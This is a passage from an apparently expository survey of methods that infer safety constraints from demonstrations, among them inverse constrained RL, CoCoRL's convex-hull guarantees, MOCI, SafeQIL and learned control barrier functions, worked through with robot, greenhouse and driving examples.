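On a simulated nine-by-nine grid with 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was to the right of the start and that move would have been rare even without the ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the learned constraints matched the demonstrations closely, but many of them were false.

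In Scobee and Sastry's experiment, 16 volunteers walked around a new obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot squares. The algorithm found the obstacle in the middle of the floor. It marked only some of the obstacle's squares, but these made the others unlikely to be on anyone's path. It also marked three squares outside the obstacle. A lower threshold would have marked more of the obstacle, but could also have marked more squares outside it.

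The method also requires every demonstration to obey the constraint. If one volunteer had stepped on a corner of the obstacle, the algorithm could not have marked that corner as prohibited, no matter how many others walked around it.

### A neural network instead of a list

Checking candidates one by one is impractical for a robot whose state consists of dozens of continuous measurements. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list of prohibitions with a neural network ζ(s, a), whose output ranges from 0 for a forbidden step to 1 for an allowed one. A trajectory's score is the product of the scores of its steps. Putting this score into the likelihood gives the direction in which to adjust the network:

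average of ∇ log ζ over the demonstrations − average of ∇ log ζ over the learner's own trajectories

Here ∇ log ζ is the change in the network's parameters that would raise log ζ fastest. Training raises the score of steps the expert took and lowers the score of steps the learner takes. The learner's trajectories come from a policy that maximises reward under the current constraint, and the algorithm alternates between training this policy and updating the network. This resembles adversarial training, in which one network learns to distinguish real examples from imitations while another learns to produce better imitations.

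The learner needs a simulator in which it can break the constraint without doing harm, but it doesn't need equations for the dynamics. An extra term in the training objective pushes all scores towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible. This term serves the same purpose as Scobee and Sastry's stopping rule, and a designer has to set the term's strength.

In one test, an agent earned 3 points each time it drove onto a marked tile on a rectangular track. Without a constraint, it moved back and forth over one tile instead of driving laps. With a constraint learned from an expert that drove laps, it did as well as the expert. Two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, learned to stay out of the region below x = −3 and also matched their experts. A version of GAIL, an adversarial imitation method, did equally well on all three tasks.

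The difference between the two methods appeared when Anwar and colleagues reused the Ant's constraints on two other robots, a simple point robot with a different reward and an Ant with two disabled legs. Both robots performed at expert level with the constraint from the new method. With the constraint from the GAIL version or from an ordinary classifier, they stayed safe but earned less reward than a robot trained without any constraint. Those two constraints apparently forbade too much, which had not hurt the GAIL version on the original task because the robot only had to go where the expert had gone.

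### What the early tests measured

The reward a robot earns is an unreliable measure of how well it has learned what is forbidden. In *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, Peng and Billard (2024) reran Anwar and colleagues' original code on HalfCheetah and compared the learned forbidden regions with the true one. The ordinary classifier was about as accurate as the new method, although it had earned much less reward in the original tests.

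Peng and Billard attribute the difference in reward to how the robots learned to obey their constraints. Where the expert and the robot go equally often, the classifier gives a score of about 0.5, so the robot incurs a cost even on safe steps. Its cost budget was practically zero, so the training algorithm kept increasing the weight on the cost, and the robot gave up more and more reward. When Peng and Billard counted only scores below 0.2 as forbidden, the robot trained with the classifier eventually earned as much reward as the other.

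*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the field's first common set of tests, which includes five simulated robots and a highway driving task based on recorded traffic. Nobody knows exactly which constraints real drivers obey, so the researchers trained software agents with known constraints to serve as the experts. The table shows the percentage of test runs in which the learner broke the constraint. The last column gives results for a variant that estimates a distribution over constraints instead of a single one.

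| Task | Classifier | GAIL version | Anwar and colleagues | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 47 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Ant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pendulum | 58 | 100 | 73 | 39 |
| Walker | 0 | 0 | 19 | 7 |
| Swimmer | 84 | 42 | 88 | 59 |
| Highway, speed limit | 33 | 14 | 31 | 24 |
| Highway, distance to other cars | 33 | 19 | 41 | 31 |

No method was best throughout. The GAIL version, which builds the constraint into the reward as a penalty, had the fewest violations on the highway but drove badly, with average rewards of −19.3 and −17.0. No other method scored below −0.9 there.

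Liu and colleagues also tested learners on HalfCheetah with violations in 20%, 50% and 80% of the demonstrations. The learners broke the constraint more often as the percentage rose. Anwar and colleagues' method performed best, but it too became much worse at 80%.

The robot tasks in this benchmark reveal little about over-prohibition. Each has a single limit on the robot's position, and the reward encourages the robot to cross it. Liu and colleagues consider it reasonable to infer that any place no expert visited is unsafe. A learner that follows this rule can still score well by copying the expert, because the benchmark does not require new behavior.

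### A game between a policy and a constraint

Kim and colleagues do not try to find the most probable constraint. They look for a policy that earns as much as the expert and is at least as safe, whichever candidate constraint turns out to be the real one. Write J(π, f) for the expected total of f over a trajectory when the agent follows policy π. With reward r, expert policy π_E and a set F of candidate constraints, the problem is to

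maximise J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ J(π_E, c) for every c in F

It is enough to check the candidate that π violates most compared with the expert. This makes the problem a zero-sum game between two parts of the algorithm, which Kim and colleagues call the policy player and the constraint player:

max over c and λ > 0, min over π: J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

The number λ is the weight on the constraint. Each round of the game has two steps:

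1. The policy player finds the policy with the highest reward whose cost under the current constraint is no higher than the expert's.
2. The constraint player chooses a new constraint that makes all the policies found so far as costly as possible compared with the expert. A regularising term prevents the choice from changing too sharply between rounds.

In the three-road example, the constraint player gives each road a cost between 0 and 1. With no constraint, the policy player takes the bridge, so the constraint player puts a cost on the bridge. The policy player then switches to the river road, which the expert also takes. No policy has used the hill road, so the constraint player gains nothing by putting a cost on it, and it remains allowed.

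This works only if the policy player always chooses the best road. Many reinforcement learning algorithms deliberately add some randomness, as the maximum-entropy model does. With this randomness, the policy player takes the hill road on 12% of trips, and the constraint player benefits from putting a cost on it. Kim and colleagues point out that with such policies, the constraint player benefits from forbidding every state the expert did not visit.

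### What the game guarantees

Kim and colleagues prove that at least one of the constraints produced during the game leads to a policy π with

J(π, r) ≥ J(π_E, r) and J(π, c\*) − J(π_E, c\*) ≤ ε̄T

Here c\* is the real constraint, T is the number of steps in a trajectory, and ε̄ is the constraint player's average regret. Regret is the difference between what the constraint player achieved and what it would have achieved by choosing the best single constraint in every round. ε̄ approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

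The first inequality holds because the expert's policy always satisfies the cost limit, so the best policy within that limit earns at least as much reward as the expert. The second holds because if the policy player kept violating c\* more than the expert does, the constraint player could gain a lot by choosing c\*. Low regret means that the constraint player has not missed a gain that large.

Neither argument requires the expert to be optimal, an advantage over methods that treat every trajectory better than the expert's as forbidden. But the guarantee covers only the policy's behaviour on the demonstrated task, and the learned constraint may still be wrong elsewhere. The proof also assumes that the real constraint is among the candidates and that the learner knows the expert's average costs exactly. A policy that is as safe as the expert may also break the constraint as often as the expert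 does.

Kim and colleagues tested the game on the simulated Ant, with one constraint on its position and another on its speed. They gave the learner 20 demonstrations for each constraint and specified which measurements the constraint depended on. For comparison, they adapted Chou and colleagues' 2018 method to search over policies, because sampling whole trajectories was infeasible with 30 state variables and more than 1,000 steps. In the last two columns, zero means equal to the expert, and a negative cost means fewer violations than the expert.

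| Constraint and method | Error in the constraint | Reward relative to expert | Cost relative to expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, game, 1 round | 0.052 | −569.3 | −270.1 |
| Position, game, 10 rounds | 0.000 | +72.1 | −133.6 |
| Position, adapted 2018 method | 0.311 | −384.8 | +1,958.4 |
| Speed, game, 1 round | 0.249 | −12.3 | +244.3 |
| Speed, game, 10 rounds | 0.006 | +46.8 | +21.6 |
| Speed, adapted 2018 method | 0.246 | +28.3 | +134.6 |

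After ten rounds, the game had recovered both constraints almost exactly, although the robot still broke the speed limit slightly more than the expert did. The method adapted from Chou and colleagues did much worse, but it ran without its original sampling step and for only one round of learning, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the original method works.

In another test, the researchers added random noise to the expert's actions. The game no longer recovered the constraints exactly, but, as the theorem predicts, the resulting policies earned more reward than the noisy expert and were just as safe.

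### Why several tasks help

A second errand can show that the hill road is safe. If the same driver also takes the hill road to visit a farm on the hill, no constraint that applies to both errands can forbid that road.

Kim and colleagues extend the game to several tasks with different known rewards but the same dynamics and constraint. Each task has its own policy player. The single constraint player may choose only constraints that all the experts satisfy, and it compares policies with experts across all the tasks.

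They tested this in a simulated maze in which the Ant could walk through the walls but received a penalty for doing so. The learner did not know where the walls were, but it had demonstrations of ten tasks, each with a different goal on the right-hand side of the maze.

A constraint learned from a single task contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and combining them didn't work either, whether by averaging them or by taking the highest value at each point. Training one constraint on all ten tasks together recovered most of the maze. The robot matched the experts' reward and safety after one round, but the researchers measured this on the same ten tasks used for training.

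Kim and colleagues give a statistical guarantee for new tasks. If tasks are drawn at random from some distribution, learning from enough of them yields a constraint that leads to policies nearly as safe and rewarding as the expert's, on average over that distribution. Recovering the constraint exactly requires much stronger conditions.

The proof requires a number of tasks proportional to (2T)²/ε², where T is the trajectory length and ε is the allowed error. For trajectories of 100 steps and an error of 0.01, this factor is 400 million. The proof therefore supports the idea that more tasks help, but it can't explain why ten were enough for the maze.

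### Demonstrations as the only labels

Most states on a trajectory that beats the expert's may be safe, but an ordinary classifier treats all of them as examples of danger. Peng and Billard instead treat them as unlabelled and use positive-unlabelled learning, a technique for data in which only some positive examples have labels. Here the positive examples are safe states, and only the demonstrated ones have labels.

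Their method first trains a classifier to distinguish demonstrated states from the states the learner's policy visits. It then corrects for the safe states among the unlabelled ones. Let f be the fraction of safe examples that have a label. If this fraction is the same for every safe state, then

P(labelled | s) = f × P(safe | s)

A state is more likely safe than not when the classifier's output exceeds 0.5f, so the threshold should be 0.5f instead of 0.5. In two of their three tests, Peng and Billard used a threshold of 0.2, at which the learner forbids a state only if the policy visits it more than four times as often as the expert does.

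The correction assumes that the expert and the policy behave alike wherever it is safe. If the policy often uses a safe road that the expert never takes, the classifier will still forbid that road. The correction also depends on f, which Peng and Billard set by hand and describe as the user's belief about how much of the space is forbidden, so the demonstrations do not determine the extent of the prohibition here either.

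The method reduces errors in two other ways. It discards trajectories that earn no more than the demonstrations, so trips along the hill road would never count as evidence against that road. It also stores the states it classifies as forbidden with the most confidence and reuses them in later rounds. Otherwise, the network can stop classifying an obstacle as forbidden once the policy has learned to avoid it, because the new trajectories no longer include examples of it.

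Peng and Billard compared their method with Anwar and colleagues' on three simulated tasks. Their method recovered the forbidden region more accurately and led to fewer violations when a point robot had to stay between two walls or go around an irregular obstacle. On the Ant task with a single wall, the two methods performed about equally well. Peng and Billard's method still got parts of the irregular obstacle wrong after six demonstrations, which they attribute to the demonstrations' limited coverage. They consider this a basic limit on learning constraints without other prior knowledge.

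### Learning without a simulator

All these methods let the learner try out forbidden behaviour in a simulator. Anwar and colleagues note that for some systems, such as industrial plants, even building a simulator is difficult. They suggest learning from recorded data alone as a next step.

ICSDICE, the baseline in Zhang and colleagues' tests of Counterfactual KKT, is an offline method of this kind. It uses recordings of possibly unsafe policies, which have an advantage over a network's predictions because everything recorded was physically possible. But someone has to run those policies first, and ICSDICE still located the hidden obstacles in the mazes less accurately than Counterfactual KKT.

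### Experts who want different things

Demonstrations may come from several experts with different preferences, so no single reward fits them all. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, present MOCI, a method that learns the experts' preferences and their shared constraint together.

MOCI assumes a fixed number of expert types, each with its own weights on features such as grass or rocks. It estimates how likely each trajectory is to come from each type, and uses those estimates to update each type's weights. It then adds prohibitions one at a time, much as Scobee and Sastry do, choosing the unvisited cell that most increases the likelihood of all the demonstrations together. It repeats these steps several times.

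The researchers tested MOCI on small grids where one type of expert preferred grass, the other preferred rocks, and neither could enter water. On a five-by-five grid, the mean squared error of the learned constraint was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for an extension of Scobee and Sastry's method and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' method. If every cell is either forbidden or allowed, an error of 0.027 corresponds to about two-thirds of a cell out of 25, and 0.25 to about six cells.

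Separating the experts into types seems to explain little of this improvement. In a further test with 50 sets of demonstrations, Shah and colleagues compared MOCI with a version that assumed only one type. The average error was 0.0233 for MOCI and 0.0267 for the one-type version, a small difference compared with the variation between sets. Both versions learn the reward from the demonstrations, whereas the method based on Scobee and Sastry's takes it as given. That difference may matter more than the number of types.

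MOCI also forbade some harmless cells that neither type of expert had visited. On average, about 13% of the cells it marked as forbidden were safe. Such errors were less common with more demonstrations and slightly more common on larger grids, where the same 20 demonstrations covered less of the space.

### Judging each step instead of the whole trajectory

When a method scores a trajectory by multiplying the scores of its steps, the trajectory can score low even if every step is probably safe. Ten steps that are each 90% likely to be safe give a score of only 0.35, and one step with a score near zero brings the whole trajectory's score close to zero. Papadopoulos and Vouros argue that this can make an agent too cautious and that it gives the agent no credit for returning to safety after a doubtful step. Their method, SafeQIL, evaluates steps individually and does not try to recover the constraint.

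SafeQIL is based on Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. A neural network called a discriminator estimates the probability φ that a state belongs among the demonstrated ones. The reward for each step then combines the task reward r with a safety penalty:

φ r + (1 − φ) log φ

With a task reward of 1, a step is worth 0.89 when φ is 0.9, 0.15 when φ is 0.5, and −1.97 when φ is 0.1. An agent in an unfamiliar state can therefore still improve its total by returning to familiar states, where it collects the task reward again.

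A large enough task reward could still outweigh the penalty. To prevent this, SafeQIL finds the demonstrated state closest to the unfamiliar one and uses that demonstrated state's estimated value as a ceiling, penalising any Q-value above it during training. Papadopoulos and Vouros prove that the combined reward would by itself keep unfamiliar states from being worth more than nearby demonstrated ones if the discriminator gave only yes-or-no answers. The proof does not cover a discriminator that outputs probabilities, so they add the ceiling, which holds only on average.

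The ceiling limits the value of an unvisited state, but SafeQIL does not account for whether the expert had any reason to go there. The discriminator measures only resemblance to the demonstrations, so a harmless road that the expert never needed can score as low as a dangerous one.

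## Allowing only mixtures of behaviour already shown to be safe

Suppose a driver takes the river road every day instead of the bridge, and the learner does not know the driver's reward. The bridge may be dangerous, or the driver may like the view or deliver parcels along the river. The learner cannot tell whether the driver gave anything up by not taking the bridge, so it has no evidence about whether the bridge is safe.

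Most methods avoid this problem by assuming that the reward is known. Without that assumption, Liu and colleagues explain, many pairs of reward and constraint could account for the same demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues still assume a known reward in the main setting of their October 2026 method, while Shah and colleagues estimate the rewards of a fixed number of expert types.

Lindner and colleagues' method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), allows each expert to have a different reward and does not try to infer those rewards. It assumes only that the experts obeyed the same constraints, and it treats anything outside the range of their behaviour as possibly dangerous.

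### Why an average of safe policies is safe

The range in question is a range of average behaviour, not an area on a map. CoCoRL describes each step by a list of features f(s, a), which are numbers between 0 and 1. One feature might be 1 whenever a car is speeding and 0 otherwise. A policy's expected feature counts are the discounted totals of these numbers:

F(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ f(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The learner estimates F for each expert from recordings. It assumes that every unknown cost is a weighted sum of the features, c(s, a) = w · f(s, a), but is given neither the weights w nor the limit ε. The expected cost of a policy π is then w · F(π), and π is safe if this cost is at most ε for every constraint.

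Now take two safe policies and a weight p between 0 and 1. Any policy whose feature counts are the weighted average of theirs has the expected cost

w · [p F(π₁) + (1 − p) F(π₂)] = p (w · F(π₁)) + (1 − p)(w · F(π₂)) ≤ ε

The average of two numbers that are both at most ε is also at most ε, so the learner does not need to know w or ε. When each policy is plotted at its feature counts, the safe policies form a convex set, which means that the set contains every point between any two of its members.

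An agent can always produce such an average by tossing a coin at the start of each trip and following one expert all the way. Tossing the coin again at every step can lead to different behaviour. If one expert passes a parked lorry on the left and another on the right, a driver who keeps switching between them may hit it. Liu and colleagues express this formally by noting that the expected cost is linear in how often a policy visits each state and action, but not in the policy's action probabilities.

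The learner then takes all weighted averages of the demonstrated points. These averages form the points' convex hull, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. CoCoRL allows every policy whose feature counts lie in this hull, including policies that no expert has used.

### Three growers and a triangle

Suppose three growers run identical greenhouses, each with a heater and lamps. One feature is 1 when the heater is on, and the other is 1 when the lamps are on. After rescaling, each feature count is the share of time that device runs.

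| Policy | Heater on | Lamps on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grower | 0.2 | 0.6 | demonstrated |
| Second grower | 0.6 | 0.2 | demonstrated |
| Third grower | 0.1 | 0.1 | demonstrated |
| Even split | 0.4 | 0.4 | allowed |
| More of both | 0.5 | 0.5 | not allowed |
| Everything off | 0 | 0 | not allowed |

The point (0.4, 0.4) lies halfway between the first two growers, on the edge of the triangle, so CoCoRL certifies it as safe. The point (0.5, 0.5) lies outside the triangle. It would be safe if the true rule allowed the two shares to add up to 1, but the learner cannot infer that rule from the demonstrations.

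Leaving everything off may be unsafe because the plants could freeze, and the learner has no evidence in the data that less heat is safer than more. If a designer knows that a feature is harmful in any amount, such as the share of time spent speeding, the designer has to add that knowledge as an extra assumption or provide a demonstration in which the feature's count is zero.

To plan for a new reward, the learner describes the triangle by its three sides. Let x be the heater's share of time and y the lamps'. A policy is inside the triangle if

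x + y ≤ 0.8

y − 5x ≤ −0.4

x − 5y ≤ −0.4

Each inequality limits a cost. In the first, the cost is 1 for each running device and the limit is 0.8. The learner has therefore turned the demonstrations into an ordinary constrained Markov decision process, and any algorithm for such problems can search for the policy with the highest new reward.

Standard software such as Quickhull finds the sides, but their number can grow very quickly as features are added. To save work, the learner can safely leave out some demonstrations, because the hull of the remaining points lies inside the full hull.

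The points are estimated from recordings of the experts. By Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error, about 18,400 recordings of one expert are enough to estimate one share of time to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. Lindner and colleagues prove that, with enough recordings of each expert, a policy in the estimated hull is unlikely to exceed any limit by more than a chosen margin.

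### No larger set comes with a guarantee

Lindner and colleagues prove that no method can certify (0.5, 0.5) from the same three demonstrations without making further assumptions.

In the greenhouse, for example, suppose the two shares must add up to at least 0.2 to prevent frost and at most 0.8 to prevent overheating. Suppose also that the first two growers want as much heat and light as possible, and the third wants to save electricity. All three are then behaving optimally, but (0.5, 0.5) is unsafe. These assumptions fit the demonstrations perfectly, and if they are true, a learner that allowed (0.5, 0.5) would be wrong.

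The same argument works for every point outside the convex hull, because a straight line, or a flat surface in higher dimensions, always separates the point from the hull. The true limit might run along that line, so the point could be unsafe. The hull is therefore the largest set that the demonstrations can guarantee to be safe.

A point outside the hull may still be safe. But if the growers are optimal and each cares about some weighted sum of heat and light, the learner can also identify some policies that must be unsafe. For example, if (0.15, 0.8) were safe, the first grower's point would lie strictly inside a triangle of safe policies, and some nearby safe policy would suit that grower better. That contradicts the grower's optimality, so (0.15, 0.8) must break a constraint. Assuming that (0.5, 0.5) is safe leads to no such contradiction. Lindner and colleagues likewise divide policies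 into those known to be safe, those known to be unsafe and those still undecided.

### When more demonstrations are enough

The safety guarantee requires experts to be safe, but not necessarily good at the task. A clumsy but safe demonstration adds a valid point to the hull. Optimality affects whether the hull eventually grows large enough to be useful.

If a reward is a weighted sum of the features, its highest value over a shape with flat sides always occurs at a corner. An optimal expert therefore demonstrates a corner of the true safe set, unless several behaviours tie for the highest reward. The learner loses nothing on a new task if an earlier expert demonstrated the best corner for that task.

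Lindner and colleagues' convergence theorem assumes that the experts are optimal and that their rewards and the new task's reward are drawn independently from the same distribution. The probability that the learner earns less than the best safe policy then approaches zero as demonstrations accumulate, because the new task will rarely need a corner that the experts rarely need. If there are ten corners and every task is equally likely to need any of them, the chance that the next task needs a corner nobody has shown is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, after 20 demonstrations and about 0.5% after 50.

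Another theorem covers experts who are only nearly optimal. In practice, the learner may still need a great many experts unless most tasks use the same few corners, because a box-shaped safe set has four corners with two features but more than a million with twenty.

The theorem does not apply to the greenhouse if the true limit on the sum is 1 and the heater and lamps can run in any combination. In that case the first two growers were not optimal, because they stopped at 0.8. A thousand more growers who stopped at 0.8 would leave it just as uncertain whether (0.5, 0.5) is safe.

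### Why not learn a penalty instead

Lindner and colleagues prove two results against using inverse reinforcement learning here, even though it also handles unknown rewards. The courier who may take a risky shortcut on one trip in ten illustrates both results.

The only penalty that explains this courier's behaviour equals the value of the time saved. With that penalty, every policy is optimal, including the unsafe policy of always taking the shortcut. Lindner and colleagues' counterexample also needs only two actions.

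A second courier has more urgent parcels, so the time saved is worth 2 instead of 1. Under the same rule, this courier also takes the shortcut on a tenth of trips. No shared penalty can explain both couriers' behaviour, because the first requires a penalty of 1 and the second a penalty of 2. If the penalty were 1 for both, the second courier would always take the shortcut, and if it were 2, the first would never take it.

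CoCoRL avoids the difficulty because it compares frequencies instead of penalties. Both couriers use the shortcut with a frequency of 0.1. If a third courier never uses it, the convex hull of the three frequencies is the range from 0 to 0.1, which is exactly what the rule allows.

Kim and colleagues reply that the second result does not apply to their method, because the method scales the learned constraint separately for each task. In the example, both rewards are known, so the method could multiply the same cost by 1 for the first courier and by 2 for the second.

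Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) offer a more general defence of penalties in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They start from Kim and colleagues' game, in which the algorithm adjusts both a cost and a weight on that cost. If the set of candidate costs contains every positive multiple of each of its members, the separate weight is redundant, because the algorithm can learn a larger or smaller cost instead. They prove that the problem then reduces to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. On Liu and colleagues' robot benchmarks, the simpler method performed as well as earlier ones or better.

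The two sets of results are compatible. Hugessen and colleagues show that, for a known reward, two optimisation problems have the same solutions. Their theorem does not imply that every policy that is optimal under the learned penalty is safe, and in the courier's case most are not. Such ties between safe and unsafe policies arise when a rule allows a limited amount of risk. A large enough penalty usually works when a rule forbids something outright, as most constraints in the robot benchmarks do.

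### Grids and an intersection

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL in simulated grids where the agent earns rewards at goal squares and may visit certain other squares only a limited number of times on average. Their baselines used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a penalty. One version received the experts' true rewards, which CoCoRL did not.

They ran the test under three conditions. In the first, the new task came from the same distribution as the experts' tasks. In the second, the goals moved to other squares while the constraints stayed the same. In the third, the experts had acted in a grid where every action worked as intended, but the learner acted in one where actions sometimes had random results. CoCoRL's policies satisfied the constraints in all three conditions and earned more reward as the number of demonstrations grew. The baselines violated the constraints, though they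 came closest to safe behaviour in the first condition.

The second set of tests used a driving simulator, in which a car had to get through an intersection with other traffic. The shared constraints included limits on speeding and driving too close to other cars. The researchers again tested the methods on the same kind of task, a new task, and an environment in which the other drivers behaved differently. CoCoRL again produced safe policies in all three, while the penalty-based methods often did not.

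With few demonstrations, however, the car was safe mainly because it stood still whenever the learner could not find a policy inside the hull. Standing still was safe in this simulator but earned little, and the learner needed roughly 200 demonstrations to reach a high return. This is partly because the driving constraints used four features. Two demonstrations in a four-dimensional space span only a line segment, and a new policy is very unlikely to fall on it. The hull needs at least five demonstrations to have any volume.

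The designer also has to supply the fallback. A car at a junction can wait, but a drone in flight or a car on a level crossing has no equally obvious safe default.

The proof of safety helps explain the success in a changed environment. It uses only the weights, the limits and the feature counts, so it holds under any dynamics as long as the weights and limits stay the same. However, the same policy can produce different feature counts when the dynamics change. If other drivers brake late, a turn that was harmless before may now bring the car too close to them more often, which moves the policy out of the hull. The learner then has to find a policy whose counts are inside the hull. This requires estimating counts in the new environment, normally by trying policies in a simulator. The guarantee covers the policy the learner finally chooses, but not the ones it tries during the search.

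### Does the learner only repeat the experts?

Kim and colleagues call CoCoRL elegant but argue that it forces the learner to "simply replay previous expert behavior", so it cannot generalise and may do extremely badly on any new task. Lindner and colleagues instead present safe transfer to new tasks and environments as one of the method's main strengths. Which view is right depends largely on the features.

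Suppose a new grower in the greenhouse values heat three times as much as light, so the reward is 3x + y. The best point in the triangle is (0.6, 0.2), the second grower's behaviour, which earns 2.0. If the true rule is only that x + y may not exceed 1, running the heater all the time would earn 3.0, so the learner gives up a third of the possible reward. The best point for such a reward is always a corner of the hull, and every corner is a demonstration. The learner can therefore never earn more than the best of the experts it has watched.

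The grid tests were of this kind. Their features counted how often a policy took each action in each square, and any reward that depends on squares and actions is a weighted sum of those counts. As long as the dynamics do not change, Kim and colleagues are right that the learner can do no better than choose the demonstrated policy that best suits the new goal, so it will do well only if an earlier expert had a similar goal.

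The driving tests were different because the four constraint features recorded unsafe events rather than where the car was going. A learner trained on demonstrations of left turns can search for a way to turn right, even if no expert has made that turn, as long as its rates of unsafe events fall inside the hull. The objection is therefore too strong in this case, although the learner needed many demonstrations to gain this freedom.

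This freedom comes from the designer's assumption that nothing about a trajectory affects its safety except the four recorded features. Kim and colleagues' learner also relies on information beyond the demonstrations to generalise, in its case a limited class of candidate constraints.

The two kinds of information can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose a learner assumes that the greenhouse has a single straight-line limit and that the first two growers both pushed right up against it. Their two points determine the line x + y = 0.8, so the learner treats everything below that line as safe, including switching everything off. This gives it many more options if the assumption is right, but if there is also a rule against frost, switching everything off kills the plants. Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery too ambitious for most problems. Their proof of it requires as many distinct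 optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, each right at the limit.

### When the hazard has no feature

Suppose the greenhouse has a fuse that blows if the heater and lamps run at the same time. All three growers know this and never run both together, but the learner records only the share of time each one is on.

CoCoRL has certified (0.4, 0.4) as safe. One way to reach that point is to follow the first grower's schedule on half of the days and the second grower's on the other half, which does not blow the fuse. Another is to run both devices at the same time for 40% of the time. Both policies have the same feature counts, so CoCoRL classifies them as equally safe and will choose the second if it scores higher under the new reward.

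The proof breaks down where it equates the expected cost with w · F(π). If the cost also depends on a missing feature, the true expected cost is

w · F(π) + u H(π)

Here H(π) is the policy's expected exposure to the unrecorded hazard and u is its weight. The growers all had H = 0. A new policy in the hull must match an average of the growers' values of F, but the hull does not restrict H, which is 0.4 for the policy that runs both devices together.

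Adding the missing feature solves the problem. The demonstrations become (0.2, 0.6, 0), (0.6, 0.2, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0). Every point in their hull has a zero in the third place, so the learner rejects any schedule that runs both devices at once. But somebody has to know that the combination matters in order to add the feature. More demonstrations with the original two features would not help, even if the growers were very careful.

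Literal replay does not have this weakness. If the agent picks one expert's policy at random at the start of each run and follows it exactly, every expected cost is an average of the experts' costs. In the same environment, the agent is then as safe as the experts were, even against hazards that depend on features no one has thought of. The restriction that Kim and colleagues criticise therefore also protects the agent, and a designer who chooses a few broad features to gain flexibility gives up some of that protection.

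Features that record outcomes can recover some of that protection. A designer who records collisions does not need to list their causes, so the feature also covers collisions caused by something nobody had considered. But the learner must still predict how often a new policy would collide. If it predicts this using a simulator without ice, the real collision count may fall outside the hull even though the estimated count lies inside it.

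## Estimating a safe set of states from data

Lindner and colleagues trust only mixtures of policies that experts have demonstrated. Control engineers usually apply a similar rule to states. They look for a region around the demonstrated states in which they can keep the system indefinitely, and then prevent it from leaving. A system that stays inside the region avoids any hazard outside it, including hazards nobody has listed. This works only if the region contains no hazards and the system always has an action that keeps it inside.

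### Barrier functions

A control barrier function gives every state x a number h(x), which is zero or positive inside the region and negative outside it. Suppose the state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action. The function is valid if, in every state in and just around the region, some available action satisfies

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes under that action. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as α(h) = h. The condition lets h fall quickly deep inside the region, where h is large, but only slowly near the edge, and not at all at the edge, where h is zero. A system that starts inside the region and always takes actions that satisfy the condition therefore stays inside.

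For example, the car in the forest can brake at 5 m/s² and cannot steer, so at speed v it needs v²/10 metres to stop. If the tree is d metres away, h = d − v²/10 is a suitable barrier function. With α(h) = h, the condition requires the car to brake at 5(1 − h/v) m/s² or more. At 20 m/s, the car need not brake when it is 60 metres from the tree, where h is 20, but it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more at 50 metres and at the full 5 m/s² at 40 metres. The distance d would not work as a barrier function, because it is still positive when the car is too close to stop.

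A safety filter uses the barrier function to check the commands of another controller. If a command violates the barrier condition, the filter replaces it with the closest command that satisfies the condition. The same filter can be used for any task, since it depends only on the states and the dynamics.

### Wrapping a set around the demonstrations

For the car, the barrier function follows from the braking distance and the position of the tree. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) instead learn a barrier function from recorded states and actions, assuming that the dynamics are known.

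They put a small ball around each recorded state and take all the balls together as the candidate region. They then surround this region with a thin layer, sample points from the layer and label them unsafe, although nobody has seen anything dangerous there. Finally, they search for the smallest function h, by a standard measure of size, that satisfies three conditions:

h(x) ≥ m₁ at the recorded states

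h(x) ≤ −m₂ at the sampled points in the layer

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ m₃ at each recorded state x, with the expert's own action u

The margins m₁, m₂ and m₃ are positive numbers that the designer chooses. Recordings of an expert are more useful than a list of safe states because of the third condition. A barrier function needs at least one suitable action in each state, and the recordings supply a candidate. Robey and colleagues advise having experts demonstrate how to move away from the edge of the region, which makes this condition easier to satisfy.

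A smooth function cannot drop from m₁ to −m₂ over a tiny distance, so the first condition applies only to recorded states far enough from the layer. As a result, the certified region can be smaller than the demonstrated one.

Their first test shows how conservative the result can be. A system with two state variables was safe as long as neither exceeded 1. The main demonstrations followed circles with radii between 0.27 and 0.33 around the origin, and the researchers labelled points on circles of radius 0.1 and 0.5 unsafe. The learned safe set was a ring between radii of about 0.23 and 0.40. Every point labelled unsafe was actually safe, including those in the hole at the ring's centre. Robey and colleagues suggest omitting the unsafe labels from such a hole if the system can leave it only through the certified ring, but the designer must then already know that the hole is safe.

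In a second test, two simulated aircraft had to stay at least 0.5 units apart. The researchers learned one barrier function from a computer-controlled expert and another from people flying the aircraft in a web-based simulator. For every starting position tested, both functions kept the aircraft safely apart. But in this test the researchers used the safety rule to choose the unsafe examples, which were states in which the aircraft were within 0.55 units of each other, so the result is weaker evidence for cases in which nobody knows the rule.

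### How dense the data must be

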